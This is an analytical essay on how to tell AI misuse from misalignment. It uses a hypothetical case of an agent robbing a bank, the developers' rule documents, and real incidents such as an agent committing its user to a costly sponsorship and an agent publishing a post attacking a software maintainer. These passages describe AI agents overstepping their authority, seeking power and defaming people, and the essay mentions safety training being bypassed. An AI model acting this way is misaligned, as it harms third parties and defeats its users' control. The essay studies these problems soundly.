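This principle is a problem for anyone who holds the attribution view but doubts that AI systems can act. If the system is only a mechanism, Brown is in the officer's position. He intentionally sent a message, which set off the machinery that emptied the accounts. The same is true in the power-seeking version, where he sent messages about his campaign and the system took the money for itself. All three thefts would then be Brown's actions, and the attribution view could not count any of them as misalignment. Sceptics about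 AI action therefore have more reason than most to reject the attribution view.

The result is different if the system is an agent too. In a footnote, Davidson considers a case in which Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and Smith also acts intentionally. Jones caused Clifford's death but did not shoot him, and Davidson leaves open whether Jones killed him. By the same reasoning, Brown caused the bank's losses in the instructed version, but the system did the hacking.

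The philosopher Joel Feinberg called the way people stretch the description of an act to include its results the "accordion effect". *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) repeats his example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. People can say that Peter opened the door, startled Paul or killed him. For Feinberg, the effect needs a suitable verb, and it often fails when one person acts through another, since causing someone to move their finger is not the same as moving their finger.

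In the instructed version, "Brown stole the money" sounds natural, but "Brown hacked the bank" sounds less accurate. In the open-ended version even the first sentence seems unfair to him, and in the power-seeking version it is false. These judgments depend on the ordinary meanings of "steal" and "hack", so they are weak evidence about whose action the theft was. The philosopher Michael Bratman criticised Feinberg's version for depending on which verbs a language happens to have. Fockner defends Feinberg by arguing that he worked in the opposite direction from later writers. He started with sentences such as "Peter killed Paul" and looked for the causal claim implicit in them, so he had no use for sentences that state a cause openly.

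Davidson holds that we can describe an action by its results without making those results part of the action. When people say that a queen killed the king by pouring poison in his ear, they describe the movement of her hand by its result, and she has nothing more to do once she has poured. Likewise, describing Brown's message by its result does not make the system's work part of what Brown did. On this account there were at least two actions, Brown's sending of the message and the system's break-in. Each may well have had a single agent, as the premise says. The mistake is to assume that each harm involves exactly one harmful action, so that finding its agent settles the matter.

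### Later acts and innocent agents

A defender of the attribution view could accept that there were two actions and look for a rule that picks the one that counts. One well-known candidate comes from the legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), they held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The second person must also intend to exploit the situation that the first created and must not be acting in concert with the first person. In the English case *Kennedy*, a man supplied a drug to a user, who injected it and died. The House of Lords held that the user's own choice to inject started a new chain of causes.

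The rule rests on the assumption that something governed by one person's will cannot also be another person's doing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré adds a reason for limiting what people attribute to each agent. Without such limits, a student's success in an examination would belong equally to the parent, the teacher, the doctor and whoever paid the grant. The limits let people regard their achievements and failures as their own, which fosters a sense of personal identity. That is a good reason for separating one person's doings from another's, but it is harder to see why it would require separating Brown's from those of a system he was using.

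In the power-seeking version, the system exploited a situation that Brown had created by talking about money, and it was not working with him, so under the rule its act clearly breaks the chain of causation. In the instructed version, the two acted in concert, so the rule does not relieve Brown of responsibility. The open-ended version is less clear, because the system was working for Brown, which suggests concert, but they shared no plan to rob anyone.

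All of this assumes that the system can count as the "second person". If it cannot, its conduct might still break the causal chain, because Honoré also allows an abnormal event to do so. A hack that nobody could have expected might qualify. As people learn that agents sometimes hack when they are stuck, such hacks become less abnormal, and the same request from Brown would connect him more closely to the theft.

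Feinberg argued that one person can cause another's voluntary act, so the act need not belong to only one of them. On his view, the more expectable the second person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies his approach to the English case of *Wallace*. A woman attacked a former partner with acid, leaving him severely disabled and in constant pain, and he later obtained euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. On Feinberg's approach, his decision to die was his own, but it belonged at least as much to his attacker, who had left him with so little to live for. The approach shows how an act can belong to two people who were not working together, but it does not make hard cases easy. The jury did not find that the woman had caused his death and convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

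This bears on the open-ended hack because Brown did push the system towards quick money. But the push was weak, because the request left many lawful options open and would not have led a typical person to crime. Feinberg would look at how strong the stimulus was and how much of the explanation lies in the character of whoever responded to it. Here most of the explanation seems to lie in the system.

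The law also recognises that one person can act through another. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency* gives the nineteenth-century English case of *Michael* as an example. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse did not use it, but her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's, so she was guilty of murder. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, stresses that innocent agency makes the instigator the perpetrator, not an accessory, and that it applies only where the innocent person's act can count as the instigator's.

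The system in the instructed hack looks like an innocent agent. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that current law treats AI as software or property, which cannot act in the legal sense or have a guilty mind. On that view the theft was Brown's own act, however many of the steps the system chose. But a child who gives a baby poison doesn't know what it is, whereas the system had an instruction that plainly described a crime. If the system counts as knowing this, it was not innocent, and the theft was its act, with Brown as the instigator. The doctrine therefore gives a firm answer only once we have decided whether the system is mere software or something that can know what it is doing.

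The doctrine of innocent agency does not help with the open-ended hack, because the mother in *Michael* intended a death and Brown did not intend a theft. Krook considers a similar case, in which an agent commits a crime while pursuing a user's lawful goal, and concludes that existing criminal law may leave nobody responsible. Krook also considers the reverse, in which an AI agent hires people through online labour platforms, as is already possible, and they may not know that their errand is part of a crime. If Brown's system had paid a stranger to collect the money, the stranger might have been the innocent agent of a system that the law does not recognise as able to act.

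### Tests for the system's own action

The attribution view still needs a test for when an action is the system's own. At least five tests are plausible. Carro and Lagnado created their three versions by varying two of them, who set the goal and who chose the means.

Another test is whether the user authorised the action. *Artificial Id* suggests recording which agent started an action, what authority the user had given it and which part of that authority covered the action. Having the user's password is not enough to show authorisation. The remaining tests are who knew what was happening and who could have stopped it. The table shows how all five apply to Brown and the system.

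| Test | (a) Instructed hack | (b) Open-ended hack | (c) Power-seeking hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the end? | Brown | Brown | The system |
| Who chose the means? | Brown chose hacking, the system chose the steps | The system | The system |
| Did the user authorise it? | Yes | Yes on the literal words, no on a sensible reading | No |
| Who knew that it was theft? | Both | The system | The system |
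| Who could have stopped it? | Both | The system, and Brown if he was watching | The system, and Brown if he was watching |

The tests mostly agree about the power-seeking hack, and they conflict about the open-ended one. Asking who chose the end makes the open-ended hack Brown's action, while asking who chose the means, or who knew, makes it the system's. Authorisation depends on how to read a vague request. "Make money quickly" does not exclude any method, but hardly anyone would take it as permission to commit a crime. (Brown had no authority over other people's accounts anyway, so as far as the bank is concerned he could not have authorised the theft in any version.)

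The test in *Acting with AI* traces an agent's subgoals back to the user's objective. In this version, the hack would trace back to Brown's objective, because the system hacked the bank to make the money Brown had asked for. But Brown did not intend the hack or know about it, and the paper gives weight to a lack of intent and knowledge when it excuses the user in its self-harm case.

Who could have stopped the theft depends mostly on facts the story leaves out, such as whether Brown could see the system's plan. The answer also includes the developer, who could have trained or restricted the system differently and so belongs in every cell of the bottom row. This question seems the least suited of the five to settling whose action something was, because a person may be able to stop something that isn't their action, as a lifeguard may be able to stop a swimmer from drowning.

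Comparing the system with a human assistant helps to choose among the other tests. If Brown had told an employee to make money quickly and the employee had robbed a bank, people would readily say that the employee robbed it. They might criticise Brown for being vague, and his wish for money would explain the crime, but they would not call the robbery his. So for human agents, knowingly choosing the means seems to count for more than supplying the goal. If the same tests apply to AI agents, the open-ended hack was the system's action. People hesitate to say so largely because they are unsure whether the system is enough like an employee.

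The two contributions may not always be separable. In the employee's case they are, because the employee has a settled character and could explain the decision afterwards. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's own decision-making puts so much distance between the person and the harmful conduct that the person often lacks the state of mind the law requires. It also draws on the view that when AI behaviour varies and adapts, human and machine contributions become irreducibly entangled. Entanglement would make it hard to attribute the theft to the system alone, just as distance makes it hard to attribute it to Brown. The records of the bank case are unusually clear, however. They show a request that mentions no crime, followed by a comparison of options in which the system chose hacking. When an agent's work combines its own plans with dozens of prompts, corrections and suggestions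 from the user, it may be impossible to tell where the harmful choice came from.

### Whose wants the outcome satisfied

A rival test classifies harms by who wanted the result rather than by whose action it was. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, gives a version that also covers accidents. A bad outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if those in power did not want it and it came about through error.

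Under this test, the instructed hack is misuse and the power-seeking hack is misalignment. The open-ended hack can be called an accident only if wanting something as a means does not count as wanting it. Brown wanted money, the system wanted only to get it for him, and neither wanted the bank's customers to lose their savings, but the system deliberately chose the theft as a means.

Grace presents the test to argue that it does not help much with realistic disasters. Her example is Bob, a businessman deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and would make his struggling business thrive. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, AI will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway, as companies buy petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be catastrophic. Eventually the systems put all the resources in the universe into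 a host of successful businesses like those of the twenty-first century, and the future is worthless.

This future satisfies the AI systems' values, which points to misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly preferred it to a good future in which their businesses did worse, which sounds like misuse. The technology's makers or legislators may also have let Bob make such a decision by accident. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI "chose it together", and that the outcome required both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment. She expects such combinations to be an ordinary way for an economy to destroy the future. Her objection applies equally to the attribution view, since both tests try to attribute the outcome to a single party.

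Readers who discussed the essay online disagreed about Bob's part. One argued that he never had the choice Grace describes. If he declines the system, other businesses will buy it and the AI systems will take over anyway, so he only decides whether his business does well in the meantime. Bob might happily sign an agreement barring everyone from using such systems. In that case, his purchase is poor evidence that he wanted the outcome, and the problem is coordination among many buyers.

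Another reader defended the labels, arguing that Bob's story would end well if somebody solved either misuse or what people normally call misalignment. The labels are then worth keeping as names for problems to solve, even when an event does not fit neatly under one of them. On this view, a harm need not have a single source. The open-ended hack also becomes easier to classify, because measures against misuse would not have prevented it, whereas closer alignment with Brown's wishes probably would have. We can therefore call the hack a misalignment problem without deciding whose action it was.

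Someone objected to the same reader's claim about Bob that if solving misalignment only means building systems that try to do what their users want, Bob would be even more eager to buy one, because it would serve his business better. The reply was that such a system would eventually hand its resources over to Bob, so the future would not be worthless even if everyone used one. That may be right about Bob, who only wanted a thriving business, but it does not apply to a user who wants a bank robbed.

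## Intent alignment and the faithful proxy

Much research on AI alignment aims at a system that does what its user wants, including what the user has not thought to mention. A system that did this perfectly would add no aims of its own, so any harm it did on purpose would seem to come from the user. We could then tell misuse from misalignment without a theory of action. But real requests rarely meet the conditions this argument needs, and the companies that build AI agents do not want them to serve users so completely.

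### Trying to do what a person wants

The usual starting point is a definition by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI system A aligned with a person H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano had in mind a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help an employer but may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or fail to realise that the employer would mind it. An assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the employer prefers them to oranges is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment" and said that a system without it is misaligned.

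Christiano's definition of intent alignment leaves out competence. OpenAI described Operator's errors, such as emailing the wrong person, as misaligned with the user's intent. Christiano would call the model aligned as long as it was trying to email the right person.

The definition also leaves out the person's ethics, because H may want anything. It leaves out harm to others too, because it mentions only A and H. In the instructed hack, an intent-aligned system would take the bank's customers into account only if Brown cared about them. Such a system can therefore fail the four-party standard of Gabriel and colleagues, which also counts society's interests.

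Christiano kept the definition narrow on purpose. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible but thinks it would include many problems that are much less urgent and probably need different techniques. He was deciding what researchers should work on first, not how to classify a harm after it happens.

Anyone who does use the definition to classify harms has to find out what a system was trying to do, which Christiano warns is unclear. A system may not be trying to achieve the objective it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, for example, but people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible. Christiano considers "what H wants" an even harder notion than "trying".

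### What a perfect proxy would do

Because an intent-aligned assistant can still make mistakes, the argument that all deliberate harm comes from the user needs a stricter ideal. Call it the faithful proxy. It meets three conditions:

1. It takes all its ends from its principal.
2. It uses only means that the principal would accept.
3. If it is unsure about the ends or the means, it stops or asks.

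Christiano's assistant also asks questions, but it has to judge when they are worth asking. That depends on how much the decision matters to H, how confident the assistant is and how annoying the interruption would be. It may misjudge this too, whereas a perfect proxy would ask whenever it needed to.

Some human jobs come close to this ideal. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish representatives, such as attorneys and personal assistants, from tools that bring about a good result. A representative has a special duty to act as the client would. They apply this distinction to attitudes towards risk, which a list of the client's goals would not reveal. In their example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and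 both put their chance of getting a table at 50%. If only average value mattered, both should try it. Nate does, but Kate books the mediocre restaurant because she would rather be safe. An assistant that knew exactly how much Kate valued each dinner, but not her attitude to risk, would represent her badly.

Suppose that Brown has a perfect proxy and that it harms someone on purpose. If the harm was an end, it was Brown's end, because the proxy has no others. If the harm was a means, it was one that Brown would accept, and if there was any doubt, the proxy asked him and he agreed. Brown therefore wanted the harm or was willing to cause it, so all intended harm by a perfect proxy is misuse, not misalignment. The only other harm that a perfect proxy can do is harm it did not foresee, which is a mistake.

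The instructed hack would then be pure misuse, and the power-seeking hack could not happen. The open-ended hack could happen only if Brown would welcome a bank robbery. We can apply the label without deciding whether the system acted, because it depends only on what Brown wanted or would accept. Clatterbuck and colleagues make the related point that misuse "presupposes a kind of alignment" between what the system brings about and what its user wants.

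The argument depends on two assumptions that a critic could reject. The first is that only the user's wishes count, whereas Google DeepMind judges misalignment by the developer's intent. The second is that Brown directed whatever he would have accepted. If he would have welcomed a robbery but never mentioned one, he has shown a bad character but has not yet done much. The second objection would not apply if the proxy always asked Brown before committing a crime, because he would then have to say yes.

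### Where the argument fails

Most requests leave much unsaid. Under "misaligned goals", OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands the request "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the user's files. Christiano would call the assistant aligned if it sincerely thought the user wanted them gone. Asking first would have prevented the loss, but an assistant that is sure "clean up" means "delete" has no reason to ask. The third condition therefore protects the user only when the assistant can tell that it might be wrong. Although the assistant deleted the files on purpose, the harm is not misuse, because the user neither wanted this nor would have accepted it. It is closer to a specification failure, in which the system follows badly written instructions.

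Systems can also pursue a user's goal in ways the user would reject. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose passenger hates to be late. The car calculates that driving 30 miles per hour over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time. By speeding, it acts on one of the passenger's attitudes and ignores the rest, such as a wish to arrive safely.

Whether a person "would accept" a means can also depend on when somebody asks. In another of their examples, a cautious saver learns that a financial adviser made a very risky bet with the saver's retirement money, and that the bet paid off. A saver who avoids risk only to protect money has lost nothing, but one who objects to the gamble itself has lost something they cared about. Brown might likewise have refused to rob a bank if the system had asked him, but been pleased to find the money in his account. A proxy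 has to go by his view beforehand, because only that view can guide what it does. Investigators usually have only what he says afterwards, when he has a strong reason to disown the theft.

A system with several principals may be unable to be faithful to all of them. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a forum post on how OpenAI tests its models, gives an everyday example from programming. A user asks an agent to prepare a software release but not publish it, and the project's own release instructions end with the command that publishes it. The user's explicit instruction presumably wins here, but under OpenAI's rules users may also implicitly delegate authority to documents and other tool outputs. The post found no test of that clause in OpenAI's public test suite, which had many tests of cases where the ranking of instructions was clear. OpenAI also uses internal tests for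 agents, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. If the agent publishes, it is faithful to whoever wrote the release instructions but not to the user, so whether it was a faithful proxy has no single answer.

Users sometimes do not know what they want, or want incompatible things. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an investor who has a say in every decision and rewards an AI assistant for safe bets. Over many years, safe bets almost certainly yield much less money, which someone cautious about their long-term future would not want. An assistant that learns from each rating therefore serves what the investor wants now at the expense of what they want for old age.

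Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that researchers wrongly treat a person's intentions as free from outside influence. An AI system that makes recommendations also shapes what people go on to want, and the easiest way to satisfy them may be to narrow their wishes to things that are easy to provide. In the paper's simulations, AI systems that were truthful, did not coerce anyone and followed human intent could still change people's values drastically, even when their influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. The simulated agents were simple and the paper is mainly about superhuman AI, so the results show how the effect could arise but not how large it is among users today.

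If the effect is real, it undermines the inference from "the user wanted it" to "the user is the source of it". Suppose that Brown's assistant spends months steering conversations towards how easily banks lose money, without planning to, until Brown asks for a robbery and the assistant does exactly as he wishes. A faithful proxy in the strict sense would not have steered him, because it neither changes its principal's ends nor adds its own. But a system that only follows its user's current wishes could meet all three conditions. Mitelut and colleagues doubt that following intent will protect people's control over their own lives, so they propose that developers make preserving that control a separate objective.

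### Better alignment and the risk of misuse

If a perfect proxy turned all intended harm into misuse, better alignment would not make AI safe. It would move the danger from the system to its users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this possibility for AGI, which they take to be future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that an AGI has goals its designers did not intend. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so the system would have a reason to seize them, and it would probably be able to.
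2. Suppose instead that the AGI pursues the goals of some group of people. If those people have malicious or thoughtless goals, it will pursue those, and the group will have more power than any existing technology could give it.
3. A long and complicated plan needs a system that reliably carries it out, so people could not misuse an AGI on this scale unless it was at least partly aligned.
4. Alignment techniques give people detailed control over what a system does, and people with bad aims can benefit from that control or use the techniques themselves.
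5. Many alignment techniques therefore plausibly lower the risk that AI takes over and raise the risk that people misuse it catastrophically.

The first step is disputed. One objection is that moderate power may serve most goals as well as extreme power does. Another is that an AGI might act on a collection of habits rather than relentlessly pursue a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer both objections but regard the step as credible rather than established.

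Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also deny that the tradeoff follows from the meaning of "alignment". The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that it does, because a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want. The two reply that it depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system that serves one company could harm everyone else on the company's behalf, but one that serves every being whose interests matter morally has no outsiders to harm. Alignment can also be partial, or "static", meaning that the system shares people's goals at one time but does not follow them when they change. A static system would be harder to use for a long scheme, although it might later become misaligned.

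The case for the tradeoff therefore rests on how current techniques work. Developers train a system to be helpful, honest and harmless using ratings of its answers from people or another model. Helpfulness and honesty also make the system more useful to someone who wants to make a poison. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users often find prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. A second technique, representation engineering, alters a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait such as honesty, but it can also make a model less honest.

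How someone can exploit a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can talk to a model can try deceptive prompts, some customers can retrain it, and usually only the developer can change its internal activity. If a company publishes the model's weights, anyone can do all three. Designers pose the most direct risk, because they can give a system whatever goals they like, and a government could force them to give it particular goals.

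The weakest step is the move from the fourth point to the fifth. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because the system would be neither predictable nor useful. This is plausible, but it compares today's systems with ones that hardly anyone would use. A developer deciding whether to improve a system's alignment is choosing between two systems that are both useful enough to misuse, so the effect on misuse depends on which part of alignment improves. As they use the term, alignment includes both training a system to follow instructions more exactly, which helps a criminal user, and training it to refuse crimes more reliably, which hinders one.

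Much of their evidence also shows that defences against misuse fail, which they accept is different from showing that alignment makes misuse more likely. Their evidence on biological weapons seems to be about capability rather than alignment. Two early studies found that access to a language model made no significant difference to plans for an attack, while later reports from Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that newer models were becoming more helpful for such work. A model that knows more virology is more dangerous when misused, even if its alignment has not improved.

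The argument is strongest against the faithful proxy, where better alignment just means closer obedience to the user. It is much weaker against alignment with a wider group or with rules that forbid crimes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some approaches need not have the problem, such as research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile prompts. Robustness blocks some misuse without obviously making the system easier to direct towards a harmful goal, although a robust system with badly chosen goals would also be harder to correct. They also recommend measures outside the model, such as mandatory risk assessments and clearer liability, because these should reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment.

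### Obedience as an excuse

Someone who knowingly commits a crime for another person is also a wrongdoer. If Brown had paid a hacker to rob the bank, nobody would excuse the hacker for having followed his instructions exactly. So the argument from the faithful proxy shows at most that the harm is the user's, not that it is the user's alone. Human proxies are also less deferential than the ideal requires. As Clatterbuck and colleagues observe, a financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but does not have to help.

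A defender of the proxy ideal can reply that an AI system, unlike a hacker, may not be an appropriate target of blame. Clatterbuck and colleagues support this with a case from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, in which an adult and a child rob a bank together. The robbery was the adult's idea, but the child carries the gun and does most of the work while the adult supervises. The adult still bears most or all of the responsibility.

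The case illustrates four levels of responsibility that Clatterbuck and colleagues take from earlier work in philosophy. Someone may merely cause an event, like the driver who has an epileptic fit. An action may be attributable to someone who meant to do it, like the child with the gun who thinks the robbery is a game. A person is answerable for an action if they can give their reasons for it, such as wanting the money. Only a person who also understands why the action was wrong is accountable for it. In 2024, Clatterbuck and colleagues did not expect AI agents to become accountable soon, and doubted that near-future agents would reach any level above mere causation. Models now explain their choices much more fluently, but this is better evidence that they can give reasons than that they understand why stealing is wrong.

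Even if the reply is right, it only clears the system of blame. Whoever looks after the child next will want to know that it picks up a gun when an adult tells it to, and will want to teach it not to, even if they don't blame the child. Similarly, a system that robs a bank on request may be entirely blameless and still have a fault that its developer needs to correct. Misalignment is a label for that kind of fault, so a system can be misaligned without being blameworthy.

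### Developers' rules

OpenAI's rules keep part of the proxy ideal. In its explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should instead follow the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of instructions. A model that does this gets its goals from other people, as a faithful proxy does, but the user's wishes count only within limits set by OpenAI and the application's developer.

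OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment when their instructions do not cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. But minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI therefore wants its models to consider a bank's customers even if the user does not, which a faithful proxy would not do.

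The October 2025 version sorted the risks of following instructions under three headings:

- Misaligned goals, where the assistant pursues the wrong objective. The cause could be misalignment in the ordinary sense, a misunderstanding such as the deleted desktop, or a third party who misleads the assistant, for example with instructions hidden in a website.
- Execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out.
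- Harmful instructions, where the harm comes from doing what the user or developer asked.

The instructed hack belongs under harmful instructions and the power-seeking hack under misaligned goals. The open-ended hack also belongs under misaligned goals if the system understood Brown's words but misunderstood what he wanted. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, called the headings reasonable but suggested splitting up misaligned goals. That would help here, because the heading covers both a system that wants power for itself and a system that deletes too many files, which need quite different remedies. OpenAI has since changed this part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, listed a new risk taxonomy among the changes, though he found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

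Anthropic's constitution for Claude departs from the proxy ideal in a different way. It holds the model to a higher standard for what it does uninstructed than for what a user or operator asks of it, and for harm it causes directly than for harm someone else freely does with its help. The constitution explains both distinctions by comparison with people. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instruction, and a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who taught a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

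An instruction would fully excuse a faithful proxy, but under Anthropic's constitution it only reduces the system's fault. The system is less at fault for the instructed hack than for the open-ended one, because Brown asked for it, but the harm is still direct, because the system itself broke into the accounts. If it had only explained a common security flaw to Brown, and he had then used it against the bank, the harm would be both instructed and facilitated, and the system would be even less at fault.

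Under either company's rules, a system that carries out a recognisably harmful request has failed, because its developer wanted it to refuse. The user has also misused it. Brown cannot defend himself by saying that the system should have refused, and the developer cannot treat the system's failure to refuse as Brown's problem alone. DeepMind's definitions also count the case as both a system failure and misuse. A chain of command also explains why Brown's instruction did not authorise the system to act.

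One could try to save the proxy ideal by changing the principal. Suppose a system is a perfect proxy for the whole chain of command, serving its user only as far as its developer allows. The earlier argument then applies to the developer. The system never knowingly does anything its developer forbids, so every harm it knowingly does is one the developer was prepared to allow. Brown could still misuse the system, but only by hiding what he was doing or by asking for something harmful that the rules permit. In the second case, the developer's choice of rules partly explains the harm.

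### Law-following AI

Rules that a developer writes for its own system do not protect anyone from the developer. In *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that the law set part of the standard for an agent's behavior. They want AI agents to be loyal to their principals only within the law, and to refuse illegal actions even when a principal orders them. They give priority to high-stakes settings such as government, where officials might otherwise use obedient agents for things human staff would refuse to do. They also propose that the law place duties directly on the agents.

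A law-following agent would refuse Brown's order to rob the bank. It would also rule out robbery as a way of making money quickly, whether or not Brown would have accepted it. A legal standard would also cover a case outside DeepMind's definitions, in which a company orders its own system to rob a bank. By that standard, the company has misused the system, and if the system obeys, it has done something it should have refused.

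The law is better at ruling out bank robbery than at ruling out many other harms. When an agent's user, its servers and the people it affects are in different countries, it would have to decide whose law applies. A cautious agent might also refuse lawful requests because the law is unclear. Some harmful conduct is legal, and some governments pass cruel laws. Suppose Brown gives up on the bank and has his agent send lonely pensioners emotional appeals for his campaign that are truthful and legal. A law-following agent could send them even if some of the pensioners gave away more than they could afford.

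## Harms to which both the user and the system contribute

No existing system is a faithful proxy, but the ideal is useful as a comparison. When an agent has done harm, we can imagine the same user working with a faithful proxy, and then imagine the same agent working for somebody else. This gives two questions:

- Would a faithful proxy have done the harm for this user?
- Would this system have done the harm for a well-meaning user?

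The well-meaning user has the same lawful aims as the real user and gives the agent the same freedom, but does not want anyone harmed. In the instructed hack, this user would also want campaign money but would not steal it.

Neither question asks whose action the harm was. The answers combine in four ways, and variations on the bank case illustrate each.

| Faithful proxy, same user | Same system, well-meaning user | What the answers mean | Example |
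|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | No harm | The user's wishes were enough, so the harm is misuse | The instructed hack |
| No harm | Harm | The system's behaviour was enough, so the harm is misalignment or a mistake | The power-seeking hack, and the open-ended hack if Brown would have rejected a robbery |
| Harm | Harm | Either party was enough | The open-ended hack, if Brown would have welcomed a robbery |
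| No harm | No harm | The harm needed both | Brown hints at a robbery that he would not order, and the system acts on the hint |

In the third row, the system would rob a bank for anyone who asked for quick money, and Brown would welcome it. The robbery would still happen if the system had a better-intentioned user, or if Brown had a system that faithfully carried out Brown's wishes. It is therefore both misuse and misalignment, and neither Brown nor the developer can excuse themselves by blaming the other.

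In the last row, suppose Brown remarks that the bank has terrible security and that somebody could make a fortune from it. The system treats this as a request and robs the bank. Brown would have said no if asked, so a faithful proxy would not have robbed it. The robbery required both a hint that a well-meaning user would not have given and a system that acted on hints without asking, so neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" describes it well.

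The first row does not show that the system was sound, because under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules a sound system would have refused to rob the bank.

The two questions also need different evidence. A developer can test what a system does for well-meaning users by running it many times on ordinary requests, but this doesn't show what a faithful proxy would have done, because that depends on what the user wanted. In the real cases below, the user and the system contributed different things, and the answers are rarely as clear as in the bank case.

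### Broad authority and no review

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology company in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. One evening in January 2026 he asked an AI agent to arrange it and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the agent searched for people connected with the event, sent them text messages and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

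A faithful proxy would not have done this, because Heyneman would not have accepted the cost, and a proxy in any doubt would have waited until he woke up. Heyneman was a well-meaning user, and the system did it for him. The case therefore belongs in the second row, with the power-seeking hack, although the agent was still trying to get Heyneman to Davos. In Google DeepMind's sense of the terms, it was misalignment if the agent could tell that he had not agreed to pay, and a mistake if it could not.

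These answers leave out Heyneman's own contribution. He let the agent send messages and negotiate while he slept, and nobody reviewed what it promised. Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave built the product Heyneman used, suggests letting a bot draft any number of emails but not send one without checking first. That setting would probably have prevented the sponsorship. The comparison with a well-meaning user doesn't reveal Heyneman's carelessness, because that user is equally careless. We also have to ask what the system would have done for a careful user. Still, his carelessness was not misuse, because he did not direct the agent to a harmful end.

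*Acting with AI*, the proposal for the law of civil wrongs, recommends classifying the harmful step and not the whole incident. It would have courts ask four things of the agent's log:

1. Did a person set an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions that the agent had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for example by making a legal commitment, without asking for confirmation?

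In the Davos case, Heyneman authorised the search and the messages. If the log shows that the agent agreed to the sponsorship to get him into the event, the agent was still pursuing his goal, but by a means he had not authorised. The paper's method locates the failure at the point where the agent went from negotiating to committing him to a debt.

The other case is harder because it is less clear what the user would have accepted. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. According to Willison (2026), an account clearly running on AI submitted a minor performance improvement in February 2026, and Shambaugh closed the submission. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

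Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent published its post attacking him eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, during which it worked at regular intervals day and night. He took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The pattern suggests that nobody was typing each step, but someone could still have told the agent to retaliate against critics.

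The person running the agent then came forward anonymously, as described in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The article calls this person the operator, but they were the agent's user, since they set its task and apparently ran it for nobody else. They said they had wanted to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. They had told it to find projects, submit code and check for mentions of itself, and after that gave it little guidance beyond short messages such as "Respond how you want." They said they neither started the post nor read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported that people had reacted badly, they told it to act more professionally.

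The agent also worked from a personality file, a short plain-English description of itself. The file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right and to champion free speech. The file's "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information.

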